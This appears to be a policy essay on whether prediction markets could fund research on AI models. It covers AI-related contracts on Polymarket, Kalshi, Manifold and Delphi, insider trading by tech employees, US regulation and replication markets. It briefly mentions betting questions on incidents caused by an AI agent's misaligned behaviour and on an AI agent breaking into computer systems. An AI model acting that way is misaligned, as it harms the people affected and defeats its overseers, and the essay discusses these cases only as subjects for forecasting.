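AI traders can cheaply read everything published about a model and work out its implications. Galanis and Mikhalishchev mention tools such as ChatGPT as an example of information getting cheaper, and their threshold result suggests that prices could suddenly become more accurate when traders already know most of the answer. But an overseer can give the same documents to an AI model directly. A market adds something only if the traders have better models, use them more skilfully or know things the overseer doesn't.

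When the answer requires a new test, the saving depends on what makes the test expensive. Suppose AI cuts the cost of reading, planning and analysis by 90% but leaves all other costs unchanged:

| What the $20,000 investigation consists of | Cost with AI | b needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 of expert work, $5,000 of computing | $6,500 | $13,000 |
| $5,000 of expert work, $15,000 of computing | $15,500 | $31,000 |

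In the first case, a sponsor could pay for the investigation with about a third of the original $40,000, but in the second it would still need more than three-quarters.

Using AI traders would hardly change some costs. Running a benchmark takes the same amount of computing whether a human or an AI plans the test. Human specialists would still need to attempt METR's new tasks, because the point is to find out how long humans take. An AI trader also can't inspect a model's internals without the developer's permission. AI could make investigations much cheaper for questions that outsiders can answer with more queries, but it would help much less with those for which Goyal and colleagues found that access was decisive.

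Cheaper information won't necessarily lead traders to buy the right amount of it. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) concluded that as the cost falls, traders buy more information than is efficient for the market as a whole. The 2026 version by Pavan and colleagues qualifies this with conditions under which traders buy too much or too little. It also finds that a policy based only on prices and the size of each person's trades generally can't correct both how much information people buy and how they trade on it. Such a policy can work if someone can verify what information people have acquired. An AI trader that kept full logs of its tests might make that verification easier.

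A large number of AI traders may also provide less information than their number suggests. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may make the same mistakes about the same evidence. In the earlier example of separate tests that are each right 80% of the time, the second test was worth about $5,100. A second AI trader's judgement would be worth the same if it were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent of the first trader's. It would be worth only about $1,800 if the second trader copied the first's answer in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, and nothing if it copied every answer.

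## What existing markets on AI have revealed

People already trade contracts on AI, with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi and with play money on Manifold. Forecasters on Metaculus make predictions without betting, so they don't need a counterparty and can't lose money to an informed trader. The two real-money exchanges offer the best evidence of which AI questions attract enough bettors to make research profitable, and of who profits.

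### How much people bet on AI

Sport makes up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, according to Asterisk. On Polymarket, sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80%.

The best-known AI contracts are about who will lead a public ranking at the end of the month. The ranking comes from Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Traders on Polymarket bet on the company behind the top model, while traders on Kalshi bet on a particular model. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives figures for each month, including these:

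| Month | Polymarket volume | Polymarket winner | Kalshi volume | Kalshi winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $36.3 million | Google | $471,000 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | Anthropic | $3.2 million | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| June 2026 | $22.3 million | Anthropic | $56,000 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking |
| July 2026 | $8.2 million | Anthropic | $1.7 million | None of the listed models |
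| October 2026 | $4.2 million | Google | $97,000 | None of the listed models |

From August 2025 to October 2026, trading in these contracts came to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Sports contracts drew about $6 billion in December 2025 alone, according to Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) figures reported in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). The AI contracts drew less than $37 million that month, which was their highest monthly total. In July 2026 they accounted for under 2 cents of every $100 traded on the two exchanges.

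Trading volume also overstates what an informed trader could win, because the same dollar counts every time it changes hands. If noise traders lost 2% of volume, a contract would need $1 million of trading to pay for a $20,000 investigation, even if the investigator captured all their losses. Polymarket's best-model contracts passed $1 million in all 15 months, and Kalshi's did so in four.

Other AI contracts attract much less trading. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists five Polymarket contracts on how high Arena scores will go in 2026. Trading across all five had totaled $95,000, including $38 in the previous 24 hours. If noise traders lost the same 2% of volume, they would have lost $1,900.

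The gap between buying and selling prices further reduces an informed trader's winnings. The AI traders in the Prediction Arena trial often faced gaps of 2 to 5 cents on Kalshi, though mostly in weather markets. A gap of that size takes much of the possible profit when the price is already close to $1. On 24 November 2026, the Polymarket contract on Google stood at 97.25 cents, so a trader certain that Google would win could gain at most 2.75 cents per contract. If that price was the midpoint of a 3-cent gap, buying would cost 1.5 cents more, which is more than half of that gain.

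### A popular contract and a thin one

One of Polymarket's contracts for August 2025 was on whether Google would have the top AI model at the end of the month. It drew $2 million from 3,554 traders, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trading. To settle the contract, Polymarket would check the Arena leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with a setting called style control switched off, and break any tie by alphabetical order of the companies' names.

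An exact rule for settling a market doesn't make its answer useful. Asterisk reports that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure of quality, and doubts that a policymaker could learn much from these markets. The markets also reward only a narrow kind of research. When a new model is released, a trader could pay people to compare its answers with those of its rivals before Arena's users had cast many votes. Before the release, usually only the developer's staff can make that comparison.

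Manifold's list *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* is closer to what an overseer would want to know. In May 2025, it had 27 traders and 13 open questions. The sums on its page were under 1,500 units of play money, at a time when Manifold was giving every new user 1,000 units to start with. The prices included:

- 77% for a deadly accident involving a self-driving vehicle with a driver present;
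- 64% for a cybersecurity incident caused by code that an AI had written;
- 56% for a deadly incident involving autonomous military equipment;
- 47% for a serious incident directly attributable to an AI agent's misaligned behaviour.

ProjectVictory, the user who created the list, decides how each question resolves. For misaligned behaviour, ProjectVictory wanted unambiguous proof that an AI had acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals that neither its users nor its developers intended. One commenter objected that there was "no way this is going to resolve yes for anything", because evidence about incidents is never so clear. If the commenter was right, anyone betting against the question priced at 47% was almost certain to win, yet the price was still 47% after the comment appeared. Even people who had read the rules carefully had hardly any reason to correct the price, because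 they had so little to gain.

The military question shows how little such a market pays for new facts. One trader suggested that scattered reports from the war in Ukraine might already justify a "yes", and the creator offered to settle the question if someone posted a link to a qualifying case. Establishing that an autonomous weapon had malfunctioned and killed the wrong person could take weeks of dangerous reporting, and would have earned a small amount of play money.

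To avoid arguments about evidence, another Manifold question, *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, resolves according to the judgment of Rob Toews, the Forbes writer who made the prediction. It had 18 traders and a price of 40%. Like Hubinger's predictor, the traders had to forecast what one person would come to believe.

### How accurate the prices are

The winners of Polymarket's monthly best-model contracts have been easy to predict in most months. The previous month's winner won again in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026, and the exceptions were Anthropic's win in February 2026 and Google's return in October 2026. Prices could therefore be accurate in most months even if no trader had done any research. A better test is how early prices moved toward Anthropic and Google before those two wins, which the monthly results don't show.

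Another difficulty is that a market may not list the eventual winner. In July, September and October 2026, the top model was one that Kalshi had not listed, so every contract paid nothing. An overseer who read the prices as a complete set of forecasts would have missed the winner.

More money doesn't reliably make prices more accurate. On the two exchanges, Asterisk examined 6,797 contracts that might be useful to someone other than a bettor. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, there was no statistically significant link between trading and accuracy. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since.

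Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 may be the best guide to how contracts on AI harm would perform. They covered specific weekly numbers of cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, but averaged only $8,000 of trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000, which they did. Asterisk found no sign that any hospital system or public health agency used the prices. Clear questions and official statistics did not attract enough traders, and nobody who needed the answers sponsored the contracts.

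### Delphi

Gensyn, the AI company linked to *Evidence Markets*, built Delphi, an exchange whose first markets were on AI evaluations. In the original version, described in Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi*, openly available models competed on a benchmark over several rounds, and traders bought contracts on which model would win. Prices moved as each round's results came in. The test phase began in December 2025 and used tokens with no real value.

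Delphi used the logarithmic market scoring rule, so traders could always buy or sell. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) argues that this suits "thin yet information-rich competitions". The company chose b from the most it was prepared to lose:

b = largest loss / ln(number of models).

With ten models and a limit of 40,000 tokens, b is about 17,400. The money came from a pool called a vault, which Gensyn alone funded during the test phase. Gensyn planned to let outsiders add money later and share in the trading fees and losses.

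The fees could, in principle, replace a sponsor. At 1% of each trade, fees on 4 million tokens of trading would cover the largest possible loss of 40,000 tokens. The flaw contract would be harder to fund this way. With b at $40,000, the market maker loses $20,000 on average and $64,400 at worst. A 1% fee would cover the average loss after $2 million of trading and the worst after $6.4 million. An investigator who found the flaw and bought contracts until the price reached 90 cents would spend $83,000 and pay $830 in fees. Other traders would have to pay almost all of the fees needed, so the contract would need about as much trading as the one on Google in August 2025.

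Delphi's evaluations could also lead traders to pay for information that the exchange is about to publish for free. If the models and test questions are available in advance, anyone with enough computing power can run the evaluation first and bet on the winner. In a ten-model market that opens with equal prices, the first trader to do this could collect almost all of the 40,000 tokens. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, and traders could still test the models on similar ones.

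Gensyn formally launched Delphi on 22 April 2026. The company had planned to switch Delphi from test tokens to real money when its main network launched, which it still expected to be some weeks away. Delphi's scope had changed too. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reports that invited users could create markets, and that an AI model would settle each one. The creator chooses the model in advance and cannot change it afterwards, and anyone can rerun its reasoning to check for tampering. However, rerunning the model won't reveal a mistaken judgement, because the model will make the same mistake again.

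The creator of a Delphi market earns 1.5% of all trading if the market settles successfully, and Gensyn takes another 0.5%. A creator could use this income to pay for an evaluation, which would be a new way of funding costly information. But recovering the cost of a $20,000 evaluation would take about $1.3 million of trading. Ben Fielding, Gensyn's chief executive, told The Block that Delphi is meant for niche subjects that larger exchanges would never list. A niche market with $95,000 of trading, like Polymarket's contracts on Arena scores, would earn its creator $1,425. Because the fee depends on trading volume, creators have more reason to choose popular questions than useful ones.

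It is also unclear who covers the losses now. Fielding said that the first markets would balance themselves without outside market makers, and that Gensyn was talking to possible liquidity providers for more complex ones. The Block reports "millions" in trading during the test phase, but traders were using test tokens and had no money at risk. According to a later note on Gensyn's launch post, anyone can now open a market on any topic, but the note gives no figures for real-money trading.

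### Trading by employees

Contracts on what AI companies are about to do show the clearest signs of private information. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff about the dismissal earlier in the year. The company did not name the employee or disclose the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of Wired's report.

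Other people may have done the same. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can follow an account, or wallet, without knowing who owns it. The data company Unusual Whales examined trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser came out, bets on the right outcome from 13 new wallets totaled $309,486. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made over $16,000, and the wallet was never used to trade again.

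Unusual Whales chose these positions by the age of the account, its trading history and the size of the bet. An employee would fit that pattern, but so would an employee's friend or a lucky stranger. Even if insiders placed all 13 bets on the browser, the public got less than two days' notice of a product launch.

Prosecutors have much more evidence in a case against a Google software engineer. In May 2026, they charged the engineer with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket from bets on the most-searched people of 2025. According to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), they allege that the engineer began using Google's internal figures for its "Year in Search" list in October 2025. The first bets were on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to come top. When the internal figures put the singer D4vd ahead, the engineer allegedly bet on him instead. Google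 published the list on 4 December.

The engineer is charged with wire fraud, money laundering and violating the Commodity Exchange Act. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that the engineer did not enter a plea at a first court appearance. Google said the material came from a tool open to all its employees, so thousands of people may have been able to see the answer that Polymarket's traders were trying to guess.

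### Whether insiders help

Hanson thinks markets should welcome insiders. Hong (2026), in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*, quotes him: "you want them trading", since the purpose of a market is to inform decisions. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to make a similar case, praising the exchange for giving people a financial incentive "to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

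This argument is strongest for an overseer when a developer is hiding something. Suppose the developer's staff have found the flaw and management intends to release the model anyway. An employee who trades on this could push the price from 20 cents to 90 before the release. If employees could trade freely and the price stayed at 20 cents, that would also be some evidence that none of them had seen a bad test result.

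But the employee is selling a fact that somebody else paid for. The $20,000 would only just cover an outside investigator's costs, but it would be pure profit for an employee. Asterisk argues more generally that many markets that seem to produce new information only make private information public.

Insiders can even reduce the amount of new information. An outsider who is still testing the model may lose the race to an employee. The sponsor would have to raise b to make testing worthwhile for outsiders, and much of the extra money would go to employees who had done no research.

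The chance to profit from trading may also change how employees behave. An employee who finds a flaw might delay reporting it until they have bought contracts, and one who has bet on a release date might be able to influence it. Developers would have good reason to share test results with fewer people, and some of those left out could have noticed a problem.

A ban on insider trading removes the traders most likely to know the answer, so prices will probably be less accurate, but outsiders have a better chance of being paid for their own tests. An overseer with legal powers loses little, because it can order the developer to hand over its results or protect employees who report them. Customers and donors lose more because they lack these powers. Developers could also let staff bet on an internal market, which keeps secrets within the company, but outside overseers would see the prices only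 if the developer shared them.

### What US law says about informed traders

American commodities law restricts trading on private information mainly when it involves fraud, which includes trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. An outsider who pays for tests on a publicly available model can generally trade on the results, but a developer's employee usually can't, nor can an auditor who has promised to keep the developer's information confidential. The people with the deepest access to a model are therefore mostly barred from trading on what they find, and lawful investigators have to rely on what they can learn from outside.

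Regulators have started to enforce these limits. In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets, after an exchange had closed two cases against its own members for trading on non-public information (Mayer Brown, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills with stricter limits, but none had become law when the CFTC proposed new rules in June (The Block, *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*). From 29 January 2027, exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

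Polymarket now forbids users to trade when they might hold confidential information or could influence the outcome. Kalshi checks where traders in sensitive markets work, and searches social media and employment records for traders' links to an event. ABC News reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. An investigator who tests an AI system and trades on the unpublished result might need to show the exchange that the result came from independent work.

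### Whether contracts on AI harm are legal

US law lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law, if the contracts are contrary to the public interest. In 2011, the agency banned all five categories outright without defining them, according to the law firm Cahill. On 4 December 2026, it approved a replacement for that ban, which will take effect 60 days after official publication.

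The new rule has two steps. A contract "involves" one of the listed activities only if its settlement depends on that activity, as Gayed explains. If it does, the CFTC then considers whether the contract is against the public interest, instead of banning it automatically. Applied to AI contracts, the rule would probably work like this:

| The contract pays if... | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A laboratory reports that a model has a certain flaw | No listed activity, so no special review |
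| Employment in an occupation falls by 20% | No listed activity, so no special review |
| A developer files a safety incident report | Probably no special review, unless the rules define the incident as a crime |
| An AI agent breaks into a computer system | Possible review, because unauthorised access is often a crime |
| Terrorists use AI to plan an attack | Review, and probably a refusal |

There is therefore no general ban on contracts about AI harm, but those on the worst harms are the most likely to face a review. Under the June proposal, as described in Akin's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*, useful information and protection against losses count in a contract's favour, while the risks of manipulation, leaks and misuse by insiders count against it. A contract on an AI break-in would offer both benefits but do badly on all three risks, since a trader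 might be able to cause the break-in.

Federal approval may not protect prediction markets from state action. The CFTC and the Department of Justice have sued eight states to stop them acting against the markets, according to WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). One is Minnesota, the first state to ban the platforms by statute (RotoWire, *Trump Administration Prediction Market Proposal Leaves Sports Trading Intact*). Delphi's position is even less certain, because the CFTC may write separate rules for markets that run on a blockchain (KPMG, 2026).

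On 3 December, the CFTC also proposed restrictions on how exchanges attract customers, covering advertising, undisclosed promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and betting with credit cards. The proposal is meant to protect casual bettors. If it keeps many of them away, unsponsored contracts on AI will provide even less money for research.

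## Markets and contests that forecast research results

The closest tested parallel to a contract on an AI evaluation is a contract on a replication. A replication repeats a published experiment with new participants to see whether the result holds. In both cases, traders try to predict the result of a test that someone else will run. Since 2012, several sponsors have paid for replication markets that use the logarithmic market scoring rule. The organisers usually surveyed the same traders beforehand, so researchers can measure how much the market added.

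### Markets against surveys

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets on 44 psychology studies that a separate project was about to replicate. Each contract paid $1 if the replication found an effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there is no real effect. The 47 active traders in the first round and 45 in the second each received $100 to bet with.

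When the paper came out, 41 of the replications had finished. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market predicted 29 of them correctly, or 71%. The average survey answer was correct for 23 of 40, or 58%. Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts reduced the survey's accuracy to 50%.

Later projects found a smaller advantage or none. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the psychology markets with three later sets, which covered economics experiments, social science published in *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018), and a project called Many Labs 2 (Forsell and colleagues, 2019). *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added a fifth set, on classic psychology experiments that students in Hong Kong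 repeated. This set had 64 traders in one round and 50 in another, each with $50.

| Studies | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 56 cents | 70% | 58% |
| Economics experiments | 18 | 61% | 75 cents | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64 cents | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63 cents | 86% | 86% |
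| Hong Kong replications | 28 | 57% | 70 cents | 64% | 64% |

Across all 131 findings, the markets were right 93 times (71%) and the surveys 86 times (66%).

The economics result is weaker than it looks because the market and the survey both predicted that all 18 experiments would replicate, and were right only about the 11 that did. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) reports that no price ended below 59 cents in the market, which had 97 traders, and that no average survey answer was below 54%.

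Counting right and wrong answers also ignores how confident the forecasts were. Someone who always answered 50% would miss every outcome by 50 percentage points. In the four pooled projects, the market missed by an average of 38 points and the survey by 42, a statistically significant difference. But much of the gap came from how the survey answers were combined. When Gordon and colleagues treated each answer as a yes or a no and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the survey's average error fell to 39 points.

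Looking only at the original p-value would have cost even less and worked about as well. Among the 103 pooled findings, about 74% of those with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These figures imply that predicting replication only for findings at or below that threshold would have been right about 75 times, the same as the market. The market's prices carried more detail, though, and their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the p-value rule.

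Market prices also overestimated replication, averaging 63 cents when only 49% of findings replicated. Predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. Of the 31 findings predicted to fail, 28 did, but so did 25 of the 72 predicted to replicate.

### What the traders were paid to do

Dreber and colleagues set b at $100, so a trader who knew for certain how a replication would turn out could earn at most $69 if the price was 50 cents when they started trading. Running the experiment privately with just 20 participants, at $5 each, would have cost $100.

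Traders had the original papers and the replication plans, and there is no sign that any of them ran an experiment. In the pooled data, prices made 65% of their eventual improvement within the first hour of trading and 90% within a week. Traders could bet on their opinion of a paper within an hour, but they could not repeat a study that quickly. If they had been collecting new data, more of the improvement should have come later.

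*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes how traders made their decisions in markets on 30 studies. In 2023, 97 researchers took part, some of them alongside trading programs trained on 402 earlier replications. The researchers received the papers two days ahead, and trading lasted 12 hours. For each set of five markets, a participant received a $40 fee and $25 to invest in each market, but only one of the five, drawn at random, paid real money, so the average stake was $5 a study. Most said they had relied on what they already believed about the claim. Others followed price trends, and some had no clear strategy.

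The markets that mixed people and programs missed by 39 to 52 points, depending on the field. In several fields, they were barely better than answering 50% every time.

Some people knew more than the papers revealed because they were running the replications. Dreber and colleagues barred 14 participants from betting on studies they were helping to replicate. Replicators already knew eight results when the first round closed and one when the second round closed, but all had agreed to keep their results secret until the close. An AI evaluation market would need similar rules for the laboratory's staff.

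The money in these markets also came from outside funders, not the traders. Three Swedish foundations and the US National Science Foundation funded the work by Dreber and colleagues, where the stakes totaled $9,200, or about $210 a study. The Hong Kong markets, which Swedish foundations also supported, paid out $5,700, or about $200 a study. The replications were an additional expense. A University of Hong Kong teaching grant supported the ones there, and Austrian, Swedish and American funders paid for the economics project as a whole.

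### Three thousand claims

The largest replication market was part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (Dreber, 2019) asked people to bet on 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. An independent team would choose about 200 of these at random for testing.

Random selection lets a sponsor collect thousands of forecasts without paying for thousands of tests. But if a trader had repeated one of these experiments, there would have been only about a one in 15 chance that the claim would be tested. As with random audits, payouts would have to be 15 times larger to compensate.

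*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked the forecasts against the results of 37 replications. The market predicted 73% of the results correctly. A rival team, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically, without betting. It predicted 68% correctly, a difference of only about two claims.

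Expertise may not raise these figures much. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports that when participants used structured discussion to assess 100 claims from early COVID-19 papers, experienced participants were not significantly more accurate than beginners. Reading a paper closely seems to give limited information about what a new experiment will find.

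Software might eventually do this reading for less. SCORE also tried three automated methods, including a market with only bots as traders, but none was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The center then launched a public contest. In the first round, ten teams scored 132 claims, and none beat a forecast of 50% for every claim, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. In the second round, nearly all the models beat that forecast, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

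SCORE also exposed a problem with resolving bets on replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports success rates from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of a successful replication. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether the replication succeeded. A trader could therefore be right that an effect was real and still lose the bet. AI evaluations have the same problem when a test's estimate is very uncertain, as METR's was for Claude Opus 4.6.

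### Using forecasts to choose tests

An imperfect forecast can still help a sponsor who can't afford to replicate every finding. In the four pooled markets, replicating only the 31 of 103 findings priced below 50 cents would have uncovered 28 of the 53 failures. Replicating 31 findings chosen at random would have uncovered about 16.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) had researchers trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the project would rerun the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. The random selection gave every experiment some chance of being tested, which Chen and colleagues require for honest trading, and added only two replications.

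An overseer could use a market in the same way to choose which of many possible AI tests to pay for. But forecasters may do worse when there is no earlier result to examine. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a study of another DARPA programme, covered 22 hypotheses that researchers were testing with new experiments. Neither the market nor the survey predicted the results well. A new AI model falls between having an earlier result and having none, since its predecessors' scores are usually public but its own are not.

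### Markets inside companies

Companies have a different advantage, because their employees often already know the relevant facts. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz published the best-known study of corporate markets in 2015, using data from Ford, Google and an unnamed materials company. The markets' forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts.

Prices in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about outcomes that would benefit the company. More experienced traders and those with better records tended to bet against these errors, and the errors shrank over time. A developer's internal market on whether a model would pass a safety test might start with the same bias, since many traders would want the model to pass.

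These markets mostly gathered what employees knew and gave them little reason to pay for new information. They also had to compete for employees' attention. Asterisk reports that Google's 2005 market was full of entertaining questions to encourage people to join, and that the author did the same when setting up the current one.

Companies did not always keep their markets, even when the forecasts were accurate. Hanson has argued that managers often dislike a forecast that everyone can see. A manager whose project is late can't easily call the delay a surprise if the market predicted it months earlier. Metaculus has had a related problem outside companies. Someone who used to work there wrote in Asterisk that it has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with minimal effect on institutions.

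### Forecasting AI for prizes and fees

Forecasts of AI test scores have tended to be too low. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with cash prizes for accuracy. Forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, by June 2022. The best result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Both benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish between leading models, but the size of the MATH error is still a useful warning, because an overseer who planned safeguards around that forecast would have been badly unprepared.

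Forecasters made a similar error in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The institute has since surveyed economists, AI experts and superforecasters about AI's effects on the economy. AI experts tended to expect faster growth than economists did. Empiricrafting calls the survey the most comprehensive of its kind, but notes that the institute paid the economists for taking part, so they had essentially nothing to lose by being wrong. Many of the forecast outcomes are still years away.

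Metaculus offers prizes for accurate forecasts of employment and wages in particular occupations through its Labor Automation Tournament. In a comment on the Empiricrafting essay, a Metaculus employee says the prizes are $30,000 for accuracy and $5,000 for good comments. Metaculus also pays a team of professional forecasters, drawn from the top 0.2% of its users, to share their predictions along with their reasoning, which a market price doesn't show.

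The prizes could in principle pay for research, but a forecaster who spent $20,000 surveying employers would have to win two-thirds of the accuracy prize money to break even. A finding that improved only one forecast out of many would be unlikely to earn that much. As in the replication markets, it makes more sense for forecasters to use what they already know than to pay for new research.

### Scoring a developer's predictions

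Chan, writing for the research organisation GovAI, proposes a way to use what a developer knows about its model without needing anyone to bet against it. In his example, a regulator tests how well a developer can predict its own model's behaviour:

1. The developer submits the model and the results of its own evaluations.
2. The regulator prepares a new set of tests on the same kinds of task, with more varied inputs.
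3. The developer reads a detailed description of each test and predicts whether the model will succeed. It does this in a monitored setting, where it can't run the tests.
4. The regulator compares the predictions with the actual results.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations, and the regulator has reason to be more cautious about the developer's safety claims. The threat of a delayed release replaces trading profits as the developer's reason to spend money on understanding its model. The regulator's tests produce new facts whatever the developer predicts.

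Setting the pass mark is difficult. If the model succeeds on 90 of 100 tests, a developer who answers "yes" every time will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. The economics markets got their 61% in much the same way. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute, to see whether the developer's deeper access helped.

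Underestimating a dangerous ability could cause more harm than overestimating it. But if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, the developer will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests grading the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, and penalising developers who consistently overestimate. The regulator could also ask for probabilities and score them with the logarithmic rule, which rewards honest reporting, then apply its own caution when deciding what to do.

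A developer could cheat by running the tests secretly. To prevent this, the regulator could withhold some details of the tests or limit the developer's time, computing and access to the model, though limits that are too strict might make good predictions impossible even for a well-understood model. Chan also concedes that a developer who is unsure how its model will behave could run more evaluations instead of predicting the results. The case for predictions is stronger when the regulator wants to know how far to trust the developer in situations that nobody can test in advance.

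### What each method buys

| Method | Main cost to the sponsor | Accuracy so far | Payment for new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication market | About $200 a study in stakes, plus the replications | 71% of 131 findings | At most $69 for a certain answer in the 2015 study |
| Survey of the same traders | Their time, plus the replications | 66% of the same findings | None |
| AI tournament or panel | Prizes or fees, such as Metaculus's $35,000 | Far too low on MATH and the Mathematical Olympiad | Only if a finding helps win enough of the prize |
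| Scored developer predictions | The regulator's tests and staff | Untested as a regulatory tool | The regulator pays for tests, and the developer for its own research |

The accuracy figures for replications and AI contests aren't directly comparable because the questions differ so much. Comparing markets with surveys is fairer, although the survey always came first, and Chandrashekar and colleagues warn that people may have answered it more carefully because they were about to trade. They doubt whether the market's small advantage is worth the extra cost. The markets made seven more correct forecasts than the surveys. If all five projects had spent $200 a study on stakes, the markets would have cost about $26,000, or roughly $3,700 for each additional correct forecast.

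That is poor value if the sponsor only wants to collect opinions. These projects barely tested whether a market can pay for new research. With the price at 50 cents, a $20,000 investigation requires a b of about $29,000, which is 290 times the figure Dreber and colleagues used.
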